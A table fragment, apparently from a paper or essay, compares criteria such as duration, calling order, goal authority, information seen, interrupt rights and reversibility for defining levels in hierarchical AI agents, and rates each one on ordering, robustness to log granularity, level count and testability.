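| Duration | Partly: every activity takes time, but deciding, acting and consequences give different answers | No: a threshold in steps relabels activities, and one in seconds depends on the hardware | No: someone has to choose the thresholds, and Jaques's apply to human roles | Partly: a log can show elapsed time, but not where an option begins or ends |
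| Calling order | Partly: it doesn't rank activities that never call each other, and a flat policy has no calls | Yes: activities that remain in a coarser log keep their order | No: a designer can add or remove a layer | No: the same tool calls fit many orders |
| Authority over goals | Yes, in a strict feudal hierarchy: each decision belongs to one level | Yes: who sets the goal doesn't depend on the log | No: a designer can add another manager | Partly: a tester needs access to the messages between levels |
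| Information seen | Partly: two levels can see the same state, or each can see something the other ignores | Yes: what a component can read doesn't depend on the log | No: detail can vary by any number of degrees | No: tool calls don't show what each component read |
| Right to interrupt | No: an action of one base step can't be interrupted | No: a finer step creates new moments at which to stop | No: a designer can give the right to any number of layers | Partly: a tester with access can try to stop an activity, but a log can look the same without the right |
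| Reversibility of consequences | Yes: people can ask of any decision whether they could undo it, and at what cost | Yes: lost data is lost in every log | Partly: "can be undone" and "can't" make two classes, but costs vary by degree | Partly: a tester can try to undo an action on a copy, but may miss later effects |
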